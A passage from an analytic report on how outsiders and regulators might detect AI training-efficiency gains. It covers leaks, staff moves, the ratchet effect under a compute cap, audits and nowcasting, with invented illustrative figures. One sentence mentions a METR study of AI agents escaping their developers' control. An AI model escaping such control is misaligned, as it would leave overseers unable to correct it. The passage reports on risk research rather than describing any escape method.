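The details were less reliable. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. That undermines the claim that the letter contributed to the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with the A* search algorithm. DeepSeek's published recipe uses neither,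 though OpenAI's may have been different.

The story could have prompted an estimator to watch for gains from reinforcement learning. But it couldn't support an efficiency estimate, because it contained no compute figure and no comparison with an older method.

### A rumour and a lawsuit from 2025 and 2026

Dylan Patel's August 2026 claim about an unreleased Anthropic model called "Metis" is hard to judge. If Patel meant Mythos, the claim was late, because Anthropic had published that model's scores in April. If Metis was a separate model, it is missing from Anthropic's December chart, though Anthropic may have left it off. After four months, the claim is still publicly unconfirmed.

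Trade-secret lawsuits make a company's suspicions public under its own name. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to get source code and other secrets behind xAI's chatbot Grok, as Konduparty (2026) recounts. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin also found that xAI had offered no evidence that the former employees used its secrets in their new jobs, the Daily Journal reported. She dismissed an amended version for good in June.

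The rulings show only that xAI failed to make a sufficient case against OpenAI, so know-how may still have moved. The suit gave estimators no advance notice of efficiency gains. Describing a secret method in a public complaint would destroy the secret, so outsiders can usually learn at most what kind of information the company wants to protect.

### What staff carry with them

Researchers who change employers bring a sense of which methods worked and which failed, even if they take no files. This can save the new employer months of experiments. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, firms rated hiring a rival's research staff 4.0 out of 7 as a way to learn about a new process, and doing their own research 4.8. But in a group of 43 industries where personal contact mattered most, hiring scored 5.1, higher than any other method. AI probably belongs with that group, because much of its practical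 knowledge is unpublished.

Non-compete agreements slow the spread of knowledge through staff moves by barring people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California law voids almost all such agreements with employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other right away. ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* (2019) credits high staff turnover with helping technology develop quickly in places like Silicon Valley.

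In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, courts can enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. A long notice period has a similar effect when the company sends the researcher home. A researcher who spends six months at home on notice and six more under a non-compete brings year-old knowledge to the next company, though it may still be new there.

Despite California's ban, former staff must still keep trade secrets. But in the June ruling, Lin held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Even an unsuccessful suit may make people more careful. Research on the semiconductor industry, summarized by SSTI, found that a firm's reputation for suing can stop former staff from taking its knowledge elsewhere, especially to a smaller company that can't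 afford a legal fight.

### Rivals can know what the public doesn't

Mansfield measured when *rivals* found out, but a secret can circulate among companies for years without reaching an outside estimator.

Steelmakers provide a well-documented example. In von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), managers at 11 American firms with "minimills", which make steel from scrap, described how they handled technical know-how. Ten of the firms traded it, sometimes with direct competitors. They trained each other's workers for free and sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. An engineer who asked for help owed a favour in return, so firms with nothing to offer got little, and the knowledge stayed secret from anyone outside the exchange. One firm kept a minor rolling method to itself for several years, earning an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained it to a competitor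 at an industry meeting.

Chintala's remark suggests that something similar happened with GPT-4, and that some people in the field knew its design before Hotz made it public. Official limits on publishing research don't stop this kind of exchange.

In the data filter example, the developer's tests succeed in March 2027. Based on Mansfield's figure, rivals would understand the method around March 2028, two months before the outside estimate. Several companies might then be using it, and their models would all improve. An estimator who saw staff moving between these companies could suspect a shared cause, but would still need scores and compute figures to measure the gain. Public career profiles show who moved and when, but not which methods they took with them or whether those methods worked at the new company.

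### How much should a rumour count?

Suppose that in August 2027, while the model with the data filter is still private, a journalist reports that its developer has cut its training compute threefold. An estimator can weigh the report with Bayes' rule:

P(gain | report) = P(report | gain) × P(gain) / P(report)

P(gain) is the probability the estimator gave such a gain before the report, say 10%. Suppose a report like this would appear 30% of the time if there were a real gain, and 5% of the time if there were none, through exaggeration or misunderstanding. The overall probability of a report is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075. Real gains account for 0.03 of that, so the probability of a gain rises to 0.03 / 0.075, or 40%.

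The table shows how other evidence would change the result. All the inputs are invented.

| Evidence | Probability of a threefold gain |
|---|---|
| Before any report | 10% |
| One report | 40% |
| A second report from an independent source | 80% |
| A second report that repeats the first | 40% |
| No report at all | 8% |

Confirmations of a leak are stronger evidence when they come from independent sources. Several experts said that Hotz's account of GPT-4 was probably true, but they may all have heard it from the same person. A later report with new, checkable numbers adds more evidence than their agreement does, though it may still draw on some of the same sources.

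Silence is weak evidence against a gain, because most real gains in this example don't leak. After one report, the estimator should publish the probability that the filter gives a threefold saving and the probability that it gives none. A single average, about 1.8-fold, would match neither possibility.

The 30% and the 5% are hard to choose. An estimator could base them on a record of past rumours, but the record would have to include the ones that came to nothing. People remember Q* because o1 followed, and a record of only famous leaks would make the next rumour look more credible than it is.

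Leaks are also a poor guide to total progress, because a journalist has little reason to report a 10% gain in efficiency. Yet twelve such gains multiply to a factor of 3.1. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, there is an 89% chance that none does, and a single leak would reveal only a small part of the total. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which most improvements individually raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, suggest that small gains are common. The few claims that do get out are likely to be the most dramatic, and sources may exaggerate them, so an estimator who added up leaks would overstate some gains and miss most of the others.

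### Protected whistleblowing

Whistleblower laws make it safer for staff to pass on information, usually to an authority rather than a journalist. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

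Neither law treats an efficiency gain as wrongdoing, so an engineer who reported only that a data filter saved two-thirds of the compute might have no protection. That changes if the developer has hidden a training run above a legal threshold. US federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. These channels are therefore better suited to exposing false compute figures than to revealing new methods.

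A report made this way can deserve more weight than a rumour because the authority can find out who made it, ask how they know and request documents. If those checks cut the chance of a false report from 5% to 1% and real gains were still reported 30% of the time, one report would raise the probability in the example from 10% to 77%. But the authority may have to keep the evidence confidential, so it could know the figure long before any outside estimator.

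## Would a compute cap lead developers to hide efficiency gains or to advertise them?

Developers already have commercial reasons to keep their methods from rivals. A recalibrated compute cap would also give them a reason to hide from the regulator how much compute those methods save, because each gain the regulator learned of would lower the cap. They would still have reasons to advertise their gains. Which motive is stronger depends on who gets the information and how the cap responds to it.

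### The ratchet effect

A factory that beats its production target one year often gets a higher target the next. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers have to weigh a bigger reward now against harder targets later, and may decide to produce less than they could. Economists call this response the ratchet effect. A salesperson whose quota goes up after every good year has the same reason to ease off late in the year.

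In Weitzman's model, the planner sticks to a rule for setting targets. Planners seldom commit to such a rule, so *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) studies a planner who can change the terms after seeing the results. In the model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment that depends on output, the firm decides how much to produce, and the planner then sets new terms for a second period.

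The payment has to be high enough to keep a low-productivity firm in business. A high-productivity firm has lower costs, so it profits from the same payment, and its profit is larger when the planner thinks low productivity is more likely. The firm can therefore gain by producing no more in the first period than a low-productivity firm would. To prevent this, the planner may have to offer a higher bonus in the first period than it would if there were only one period, in effect paying the firm to reveal its productivity. Tirole and Laffont (1988) found that when the planner can't commit to future terms, firms of different ability tend to behave alike at first, so the planner learns little about them.

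The analogy with AI is imperfect because factories that hold back leave the planner with less output, while developers that hide efficiency gains leave the regulator with models more capable than the cap was supposed to allow.

### A developer under a cap

Suppose the law caps training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator reviews the cap once, between two periods. In the first period, a developer doubles its efficiency. If the regulator finds out, it halves the cap to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer's effective compute in the second period is 10²⁶, the same as before the efficiency gain. If the regulator doesn't find out, the cap stays the same and effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶.

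| What the developer does | Effective compute, period 1 | Cap, period 2 | Effective compute, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the gain openly | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Saves the gain for period 2 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Uses the gain and hides it | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

A developer that holds the method back, as a factory manager might, loses as much in the first period as it protects in the second. It does best by using the method immediately and hiding how much the method saves. If the doubling is worth $1 billion per period and the developer has a 60% chance of hiding it, trying to hide it is worth $600 million on average. The developer will disclose the doubling only if disclosure brings in more than that.

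An enforced cap would make hiding harder in one respect. Outsiders can miss an efficiency gain when they overestimate a model's training compute, but under this cap they would know that no model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer already training at the limit released a much better model, extra training compute couldn't explain the improvement. The developer might still hide the gain by attributing the improvement to longer reasoning at answer time, or by keeping its best model for internal use.

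A cap would also make efficiency gains more valuable, because developers could no longer improve their models with bigger training runs. Anthropic raised a related objection after OpenAI proposed common limits based on pretraining loss. As Lorica summarizes it, developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Under a compute cap, reinforcement learning would count towards the limit, but developers would be just as free to look for better methods.

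Experiments suggest that the ratchet effect depends heavily on competition. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied employers who could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect, which was otherwise substantial. An AI developer can't change regulators as easily as a worker changes jobs, and if it could, countries might compete for developers by offering looser caps. Evidence from real companies is less clear, because the tests used in earlier studies can detect the effect where there is none (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, *The Ratchet Effect*, 2020).

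### When one company's gain lowers everyone's cap

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, all train at the cap, and only A has doubled its efficiency. If the regulator halves the cap for everyone, A's effective compute falls to 10²⁶, and B and C fall to 5 × 10²⁵ each. B and C have lost half their effective compute because of a method they don't have. A's relative position hasn't improved, since it had twice as much effective compute as each of the others before the cap fell.

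A developer that trains well below the cap, however, has a reason to advertise its efficiency. If A's best model needs only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, A can carry on unchanged under a cap of 5 × 10²⁵, although with less room to grow, while B and C have to halve their largest training runs. Economists call this kind of tactic "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar charge in October 2026, complaining that a safety bill written by Anthropic would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models and eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that on 30 November he added that the costs could give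 better-funded companies an edge, and that he estimated the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Sacks's figure was at least ten times too high for those models.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. According to IT之家, he said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under the rules.

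Both could be right, because they are comparing Anthropic with different companies. A large rival whose models take more than 10²⁶ FLOP is covered either way, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ adds duties for Anthropic but few for that rival. A startup with a model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also gain new duties and have less money to pay for them.

### The carmakers and smog

Regulators of car emissions faced a similar problem. A carmaker that builds a cleaner engine shows that a stricter standard is feasible, and may soon have to meet one. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyzes this as a game in which firms have reason to conceal what they can achieve.

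Developers can hide efficiency gains more easily if no competitor reveals its own. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the suit accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents for them. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the suit alleged they had been "hindering and delaying" such devices since as early as 1953. The government had encouraged carmakers to work together on reducing pollution.

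After eight months of negotiation, the companies settled the case before trial by accepting a consent decree, which a court can enforce. They did not admit guilt or pay a fine. The final judgment is dated 29 October 1969 in Justice Department records, and the Supreme Court left it in place in *City of New York v. United States* (1970). The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

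How much the alleged conspiracy delayed cleaner cars is therefore unknown. Private plaintiffs later challenged a 1955 agreement under which the carmakers licensed their patents to one another, but conceded that their case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, didn't involve proving any specific delay. The economic concern is still reasonable, because a company that has to share its inventions gains little by being first. AI developers that want common limits may also need to exchange sensitive figures, and sending them to a regulator would carry less risk of collusion than sharing them with each other.

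### Reasons to advertise

Customers pay for capable models, so a developer that hides a gain by holding a model back loses sales. Investors like to hear that a company can get the same result for less. Researchers often want credit for their work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish. DeepSeek described its methods and training compute in detail, and became famous partly for how little its models had cost to train.

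Companies also disclose figures to support arguments about safety. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's pretraining losses would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh that. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and METR's Ajeya Cotra hoping that other companies would follow. Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published them, describing this as "responding in kind".

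A developer can act on some of these motives without revealing the figure that a regulator would need. Customers will buy a better model even if they don't know what made it better, and a developer can publish a method without reporting how much compute it saves at the largest scale. A developer could therefore advertise its model widely and still hide the size of the efficiency gain.

### How companies behave without a cap

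Companies have done all this without a binding compute cap. They currently face little legal risk from appearing efficient, so their behaviour mainly shows how they weigh the value of publicity against competitive concerns.

Developers tend to publish selected results and withhold the details. McCandlish thought Anthropic's training compute had become too important to keep secret, despite the competitive disadvantage of disclosing it, but the company gave only an upper limit. Alongside that limit, it claimed to be more efficient than its peers, which was also good publicity.

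METR's experience suggests that companies guard efficiency figures more closely than some information about risk. In early 2026 METR studied the danger of AI agents escaping their developers' control, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redactions affected information important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted much more of METR's later assessment of the company's research pace, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that Bot Mutiny lists. It therefore withheld the size of its gains as well as the methods behind them. The two assessments covered different subjects and different sets of companies, which may explain part of the contrast.

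Anthropic has since volunteered more figures about its internal work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, but it doesn't include a measure of training efficiency.

A cap would discourage developers from publishing even headline figures. A company that announced it had doubled its efficiency might please investors today, but under the cap in the example, the announcement would halve its limit in the next period. Companies would therefore probably disclose less than they do now. OpenAI's decision to publish its losses while proposing limits based on them gives some reason to doubt this. But it was proposing that developers adopt those limits themselves, and it might be less forthcoming with a regulator that could impose a stricter limit.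 Developers would most likely advertise what their models can do and say little about how much of it came from training efficiency.

### Adjusting the cap by an average

A regulator can weaken the ratchet effect by making each developer's cap depend less on that developer's own gains. The table uses the earlier case in which A doubles its efficiency, B and C make no gain, and all three train at their caps. The averages are geometric, so the average gain across the three is the cube root of two, or about 1.26.

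| What the regulator bases each cap on | A's effective compute | B's and C's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| No known gain, because A hides it | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The most efficient developer | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The average of all three | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |
| The average of the other two | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |

If developer A discloses the gain, it loses half its effective compute when the cap is based on the most efficient developer, about a fifth when the cap is based on the average of all three, and nothing when the cap is based on the average of the other two.

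Basing A's cap only on the gains B and C report removes A's reason to hide its own gain, but gives A a reason to exaggerate it, since B and C would then have to cut back. If all three agreed to report no gains, every cap would stay the same. The Justice Department accused the carmakers of a similar agreement, and a few AI companies could maintain one more easily than a large industry could. Using averages also leaves the most efficient developer well above the intended limit, even when everyone reports honestly, which is a serious flaw if the regulator is mainly worried about the single most capable model.

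### Delays and rewards

A regulator could promise not to count a disclosed gain for a fixed time, much as a patent gives an inventor temporary protection. If the protection lasted two years, the developer in the example could disclose its gain and keep its advantage for that long. But at the published rates of 2.8 to 6 times a year, two years of uncounted gains would multiply effective compute by about 8 to 36, so the cap would need a large safety margin from the start.

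Developers would also have to believe the promise. Freixas and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that planners can't bind themselves this way. A government that learned of a dangerous jump in ability would have strong reasons to lower the cap early, and developers would know that.

The regulator could also reward disclosure by offsetting only part of the gain. Dividing the cap by the square root of two instead of by two would lower it to 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and leave the developer with an effective compute of 1.4 × 10²⁶. This resembles the higher first-period bonus in the planning model. However, the reward is more of the effective compute that the cap is meant to limit. A cash reward avoids that problem, but developers might collect it for old methods presented as new. In the model of Tirole and Laffont, the firm can also quit after the first period. A developer could similarly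 take the reward and then move its training abroad.

Rewarding publication would be riskier still. backslashN notes that Plan A, a proposed framework for an international agreement, would allow algorithmic progress to be public because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If dangerous models soon need only smaller clusters, publishing a method would help developers that nobody is monitoring. A regulator should therefore reward developers for reporting their methods to it confidentially.

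### Audits and confidential reports

Audits can reduce the benefit of hiding a gain. In the two-period example, an attempt to hide the doubling was worth $600 million. If disclosing it would have brought in $200 million, the net benefit of hiding it is $400 million. An audit with an independent 20% chance of exposing the gain would lower the chance of keeping it secret from 60% to 48%, and the net benefit to $280 million. If only the audit can prove deliberate concealment, a fine would have to exceed $1.4 billion to outweigh that remaining benefit.

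Auditors could probably verify training compute well enough to enforce a cap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the work its chips do. Each entry would include the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, the model and the data. They think their basic method would leave too many loopholes, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

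Efficiency is harder to audit because the database wouldn't contain it. The entries might show that a developer had changed its data, but to find out how much compute the change had saved, an auditor would have to train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods. A developer that feared the result could choose not to run this comparison, and would then have no figure to report.

When a figure does exist, a company may be able to report it favorably without lying. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. If a rule took effect at exactly two, a company could report whichever side of such a range suited it, and a penalty for false statements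 would rarely apply.

Confidential reporting would keep the figures from rivals, which Anthropic said was its aim in redacting them. METR has read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, which shows that confidential reporting is practical. Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

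Keeping reports secret from rivals doesn't remove the ratchet effect, though, because the regulator that receives the reports also lowers the cap. If the regulator halves the cap soon after one developer's unexpected success, competitors can infer that somebody has doubled its efficiency. Fixed review dates and averaged figures would make that inference harder. Confidential reports would therefore work best if each developer's cap were based on other developers' gains, though auditors would still have to watch for exaggeration and collusion.

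A legal duty to report efficiency gains would help against both hiding and inflating them, because either would then be a breach. Lawmakers could extend whistleblower protection to staff who reported a breach.

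## Can methods for estimating the current state of the economy be applied to AI efficiency?

Until developers are required to report their efficiency gains, regulators will have to work with late and incomplete figures, as economic policymakers always have. A central bank sets interest rates before anyone knows how fast the economy grew last month. Statisticians can estimate that growth early, measure the errors in their estimates and allow for data that has not arrived. Outside estimators of AI efficiency could borrow some of these methods, but most of the methods depend on an accurate final figure, which may never exist for AI efficiency.

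### First estimates and revisions

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, about 30 days after each quarter ends. It revises the estimate as fuller data comes in from surveys, companies and tax records. The table shows the average size of the revisions to GDP growth at an annual rate, whether up or down, for quarters from 1996 to 2022.

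| Estimate | Published | Average change from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 30 days after the quarter | – |
| Second | 60 days | 0.5 points |
| Third | 90 days | 0.6 points |
| Latest | After updates every September and an overhaul about every five years | 1.2 to 1.3 points |

If the first estimate is 2% growth, the latest figure is typically about 0.7% or 3.3%. The early estimates are still useful. According to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023), they get the direction of change right 95% of the time, and correctly place growth above, near or below its trend 78% of the time. BEA (2026) also reports that the average revision has more than halved since 2010–2014.

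A good record doesn't rule out a large error, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of payroll jobs from a monthly survey, then checks the result once a year against tax records that nearly all employers have to file. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) reported that the survey estimate for March 2025 was about 911,000 jobs too high. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, in February 2026, 11 months after the month being corrected. Over the previous ten years, the correction had averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%. The next correction looks small again, with a preliminary estimate of 79,000 jobs in BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

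### Noise or news?

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two reasons for a revision. In the first, which they call noise, the initial estimate contains a measurement error, such as one from a small sample, that better data later removes. In the second, which they call news, the initial estimate was the best possible forecast from the data available, and the revision reflects information that nobody had at the time.

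Data on past revisions can show whether they remove noise or add news. If they remove noise, an unusually high first estimate tends to come down later, so a careful user can partly predict the revision. If they add news, nothing known at the time of the first estimate predicts them. Successive estimates also become less variable as noise is removed, but more variable as news is added, because a good forecast varies less than the quantity it forecasts.

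Mankiw and Shapiro examined five successive estimates of US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, for each of 29 quarters between 1975 and 1982. Revisions to real growth between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Earlier estimates, interest rates and share prices did not predict the revisions, and later estimates varied more than earlier ones. Both results suggest that the revisions reflected news, meaning information that was not available when the earlier estimates were made, although Mankiw and Shapiro warn that their sample was small.

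Whether to adjust an early estimate of AI efficiency depends on the kind of error it contains. As a made-up example, suppose efficiency usually improves fourfold a year and the first estimate for this year is ninefold. If ninefold is already the best forecast from the available data, it needs no adjustment. If it is a noisy measurement, and the noise is as large as the real variation between years, the best guess is the geometric mean of the usual rate and the first estimate, √(4 × 9) = 6.

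Benchmark errors and guessed compute figures probably make estimates of AI efficiency noisy, so extreme results deserve some discounting. No one knows how large the discount should be. Working it out would take many pairs of first and final estimates, and outside estimators have often changed their data and methods at the same time.

### Old decisions and new data

Revisions also change what a policy rule recommends. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, demonstrated this with the Taylor rule, a simple formula for a central bank's interest rate:

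interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output differs from its potential, meaning what it could produce without overheating. In the working-paper version, Orphanides (1997) applied the formula to every quarter from 1987 to 1992, using the estimates Federal Reserve staff had at the time. He then repeated the calculation using the figures for those quarters as they stood in late 1994.

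The two sets of recommendations differed with a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and by almost 2 points in the worst quarter. The actual interest rate usually changed by less than that from one quarter to the next. Most of the average difference came from the output gap, which was estimated at −1.25% at the time and −0.23% after revision. Under the formula, that one-point change raises the recommended rate by half a point. The recommendations were also slow to settle. A year after each quarter, the recommendation for that quarter had moved by as much as 1.7 points.

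Revised data can also mislead people about why officials acted as they did. In 1992, the Federal Reserve's interest rate was below the rate that the Taylor rule gives with revised data, and some observers explained the gap as a response to strains in the financial system. With the data available in 1992, the Fed's rate was above the rule's rate, so there was no unusually low rate to explain.

Potential output is a closer parallel to training efficiency than GDP is. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from other data, and they find the latest quarter hardest to judge. Within the first year, though, most of the changes in estimates of the output gap came from revisions to ordinary output data. A test of a rule for recalibrating a compute threshold should therefore use the efficiency estimates that were available at each date, because today's estimates include information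 that wasn't available then.

### How a nowcast works

A nowcast is an estimate of the present value of something whose full data arrive later. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, an article that appeared in a journal in 2008, built one for US GDP from about 200 monthly series, including employment, prices, industrial production, interest rates and business surveys. Fitting a separate effect for each series would need far more data than exists. But the series tend to rise and fall together, so the model describes each one with two common factors:

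series = average + a × factor 1 + b × factor 2 + the series' own variation

The model first sets aside the most recent months, for which some series are missing, and estimates the two factors that best capture the common movement in the remaining data. It also estimates how the factors change from month to month. It then adds back the recent months, where some series stop earlier than others, a pattern Giannone and colleagues call the "jagged edge". A method called the Kalman smoother combines a forecast of the factors with the available data, giving no weight to missing values.

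The last step turns the factors into growth. A regression on past quarters shows how GDP growth has moved with the two factors, and the same relation gives the estimate for the current quarter. The model repeats the calculation at each data release. If it expected a business survey to read 10 and the survey reads 15, and each point of surprise is worth 0.04 points of growth, the nowcast rises by 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented.)

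Giannone and colleagues tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004. In the first month of a quarter, it was less accurate than assuming constant growth, because almost no data for that quarter existed yet. It became more accurate in the second month, once the employment report was out. An early survey of businesses around Philadelphia had a large effect on accuracy. Industrial production, a much more direct measure of output, added little because earlier releases had already provided most of that information. The test slightly favored the model, since it followed the release calendar but used data as revised by March 2005.

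### What could go into an AI nowcast

In spring 2026, Todd made an informal nowcast of AI progress to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview marked an acceleration, using benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. On Anthropic's capability index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's index found that it was on trend. Todd thought it was too early to tell, and that the most likely explanation was a fluke or one unusually large training run. METR's November evidence made a one-time jump much less plausible. About seven months before that evidence, the spring indicators had given reason to ask whether progress was accelerating, but they weren't enough to answer the question.

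A more formal nowcast could use the following indicators.

| Indicator | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of performance | As soon as a model is on sale | Training costs. It also reflects hardware and profit margins |
| Rental price of chips | Continuously | Whether better methods or higher demand moved the price |
| Chip supply | Quarterly | How much compute went into any one model |
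| Compute spending | With company reports or outside estimates | How well the compute was used |
| Open-model results | Roughly two to nine months after the closed model | Whatever the leading developers have found since |
| Disclosed loss curves | When a developer chooses | Training compute, and gains from reinforcement learning |

Price data are available early but are hard to interpret. Stewart reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. Todd puts the usual fall in the price of compute at 30% a year, which would leave a ninefold yearly gain from everything except hardware. The 30% figure is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips launched about nine years apart, in which the newer chip gives 37 times the performance per dollar. But the ninefold gain is in running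 models rather than training them, and some of it may come from developers accepting lower profits.

Rising chip prices can also hide part of an efficiency gain. Todd found that chip prices had risen 30% in four months. If the price of a given level of performance halves while chip rents rise 30%, and margins don't change, the computation needed for that performance has fallen by a factor of 2 × 1.3, or 2.6.

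Data on chip supply help to separate gains from better hardware from gains from better methods, and they limit how much compute all developers together can have used. But the growth of supply depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the past year's growth at 2.6-fold for compute capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents. Someone who counted only operations could mistake the difference for better algorithms.

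Compute spending has the advantage of coming before the gains it pays for. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Epoch AI says Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its research compute grew fourfold and labour stayed the same, the pace would rise by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Tadepalli argues that allowing for growth in research compute lowers the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. If so, someone watching the company's research budget could have anticipated part of the speed-up. But the exponents are assumptions, and the fourfold figure is for total spending, which includes compute for serving customers.

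Loss curves could become the most valuable indicator. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Pachocki wants it to become a common measure across companies. If companies published loss and training compute every quarter, outsiders would see a gain in pretraining without waiting for benchmarks. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one set of losses, without compute figures.

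Combining all this in a factor model would be difficult. The GDP model uses GDP figures going back to the 1980s to estimate how its indicators relate to growth, but no comparable series of true efficiency gains exists. The indicators' histories are also short. Epoch AI's quarterly series on chip performance per dollar, for example, begins in 2023. The factor that the indicators share might also be investment rather than efficiency. When investment rises, companies buy more chips, spend more on compute and train bigger models, even if nobody has found a better method.

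### Techniques that nobody has reported yet

Epidemiologists have a simpler method for incomplete counts. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, describe how late reports made Sweden's most recent days always appear to have the fewest cases, which created an illusion of steady improvement. The correction divides the count by the share that has usually arrived by that point:

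estimated total = number known / share normally known by now

For example, *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) cites a finding that 75% of dengue hemorrhagic fever cases in Thailand reached the health ministry within ten weeks. If the ministry had reports of 150 cases from ten weeks ago, it would estimate that 200 had occurred. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim.

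For AI, the method would estimate how many new training techniques developers are already using in secret. The AI figures from here on are invented. Suppose that 40% of the techniques developers adopt in a year are public by the end of it. If outsiders know of four from the past year, they would estimate that developers adopted 4 / 0.4 = 10, including six that are still secret.

Correcting each period separately is better because older techniques have had longer to become public. Suppose developers adopt ten techniques every quarter, and by the end of the year 80% of those from the first quarter are public, 50% from the second, 20% from the third and 10% from the fourth. A plain count gives 8, 5, 2 and 1, so adoption appears to have almost stopped. Dividing each count by the share that is public gives the correct figure of ten for every quarter.

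In practice the counts would vary by chance, and this variation matters more as the share falls. The next table assumes that outsiders know of four techniques and that each technique becomes public independently of the others.

| Share public by now | Estimated total | 90% range for the true total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| 40% | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 8 to 43 |
| 10% | 40 | 15 to 88 |

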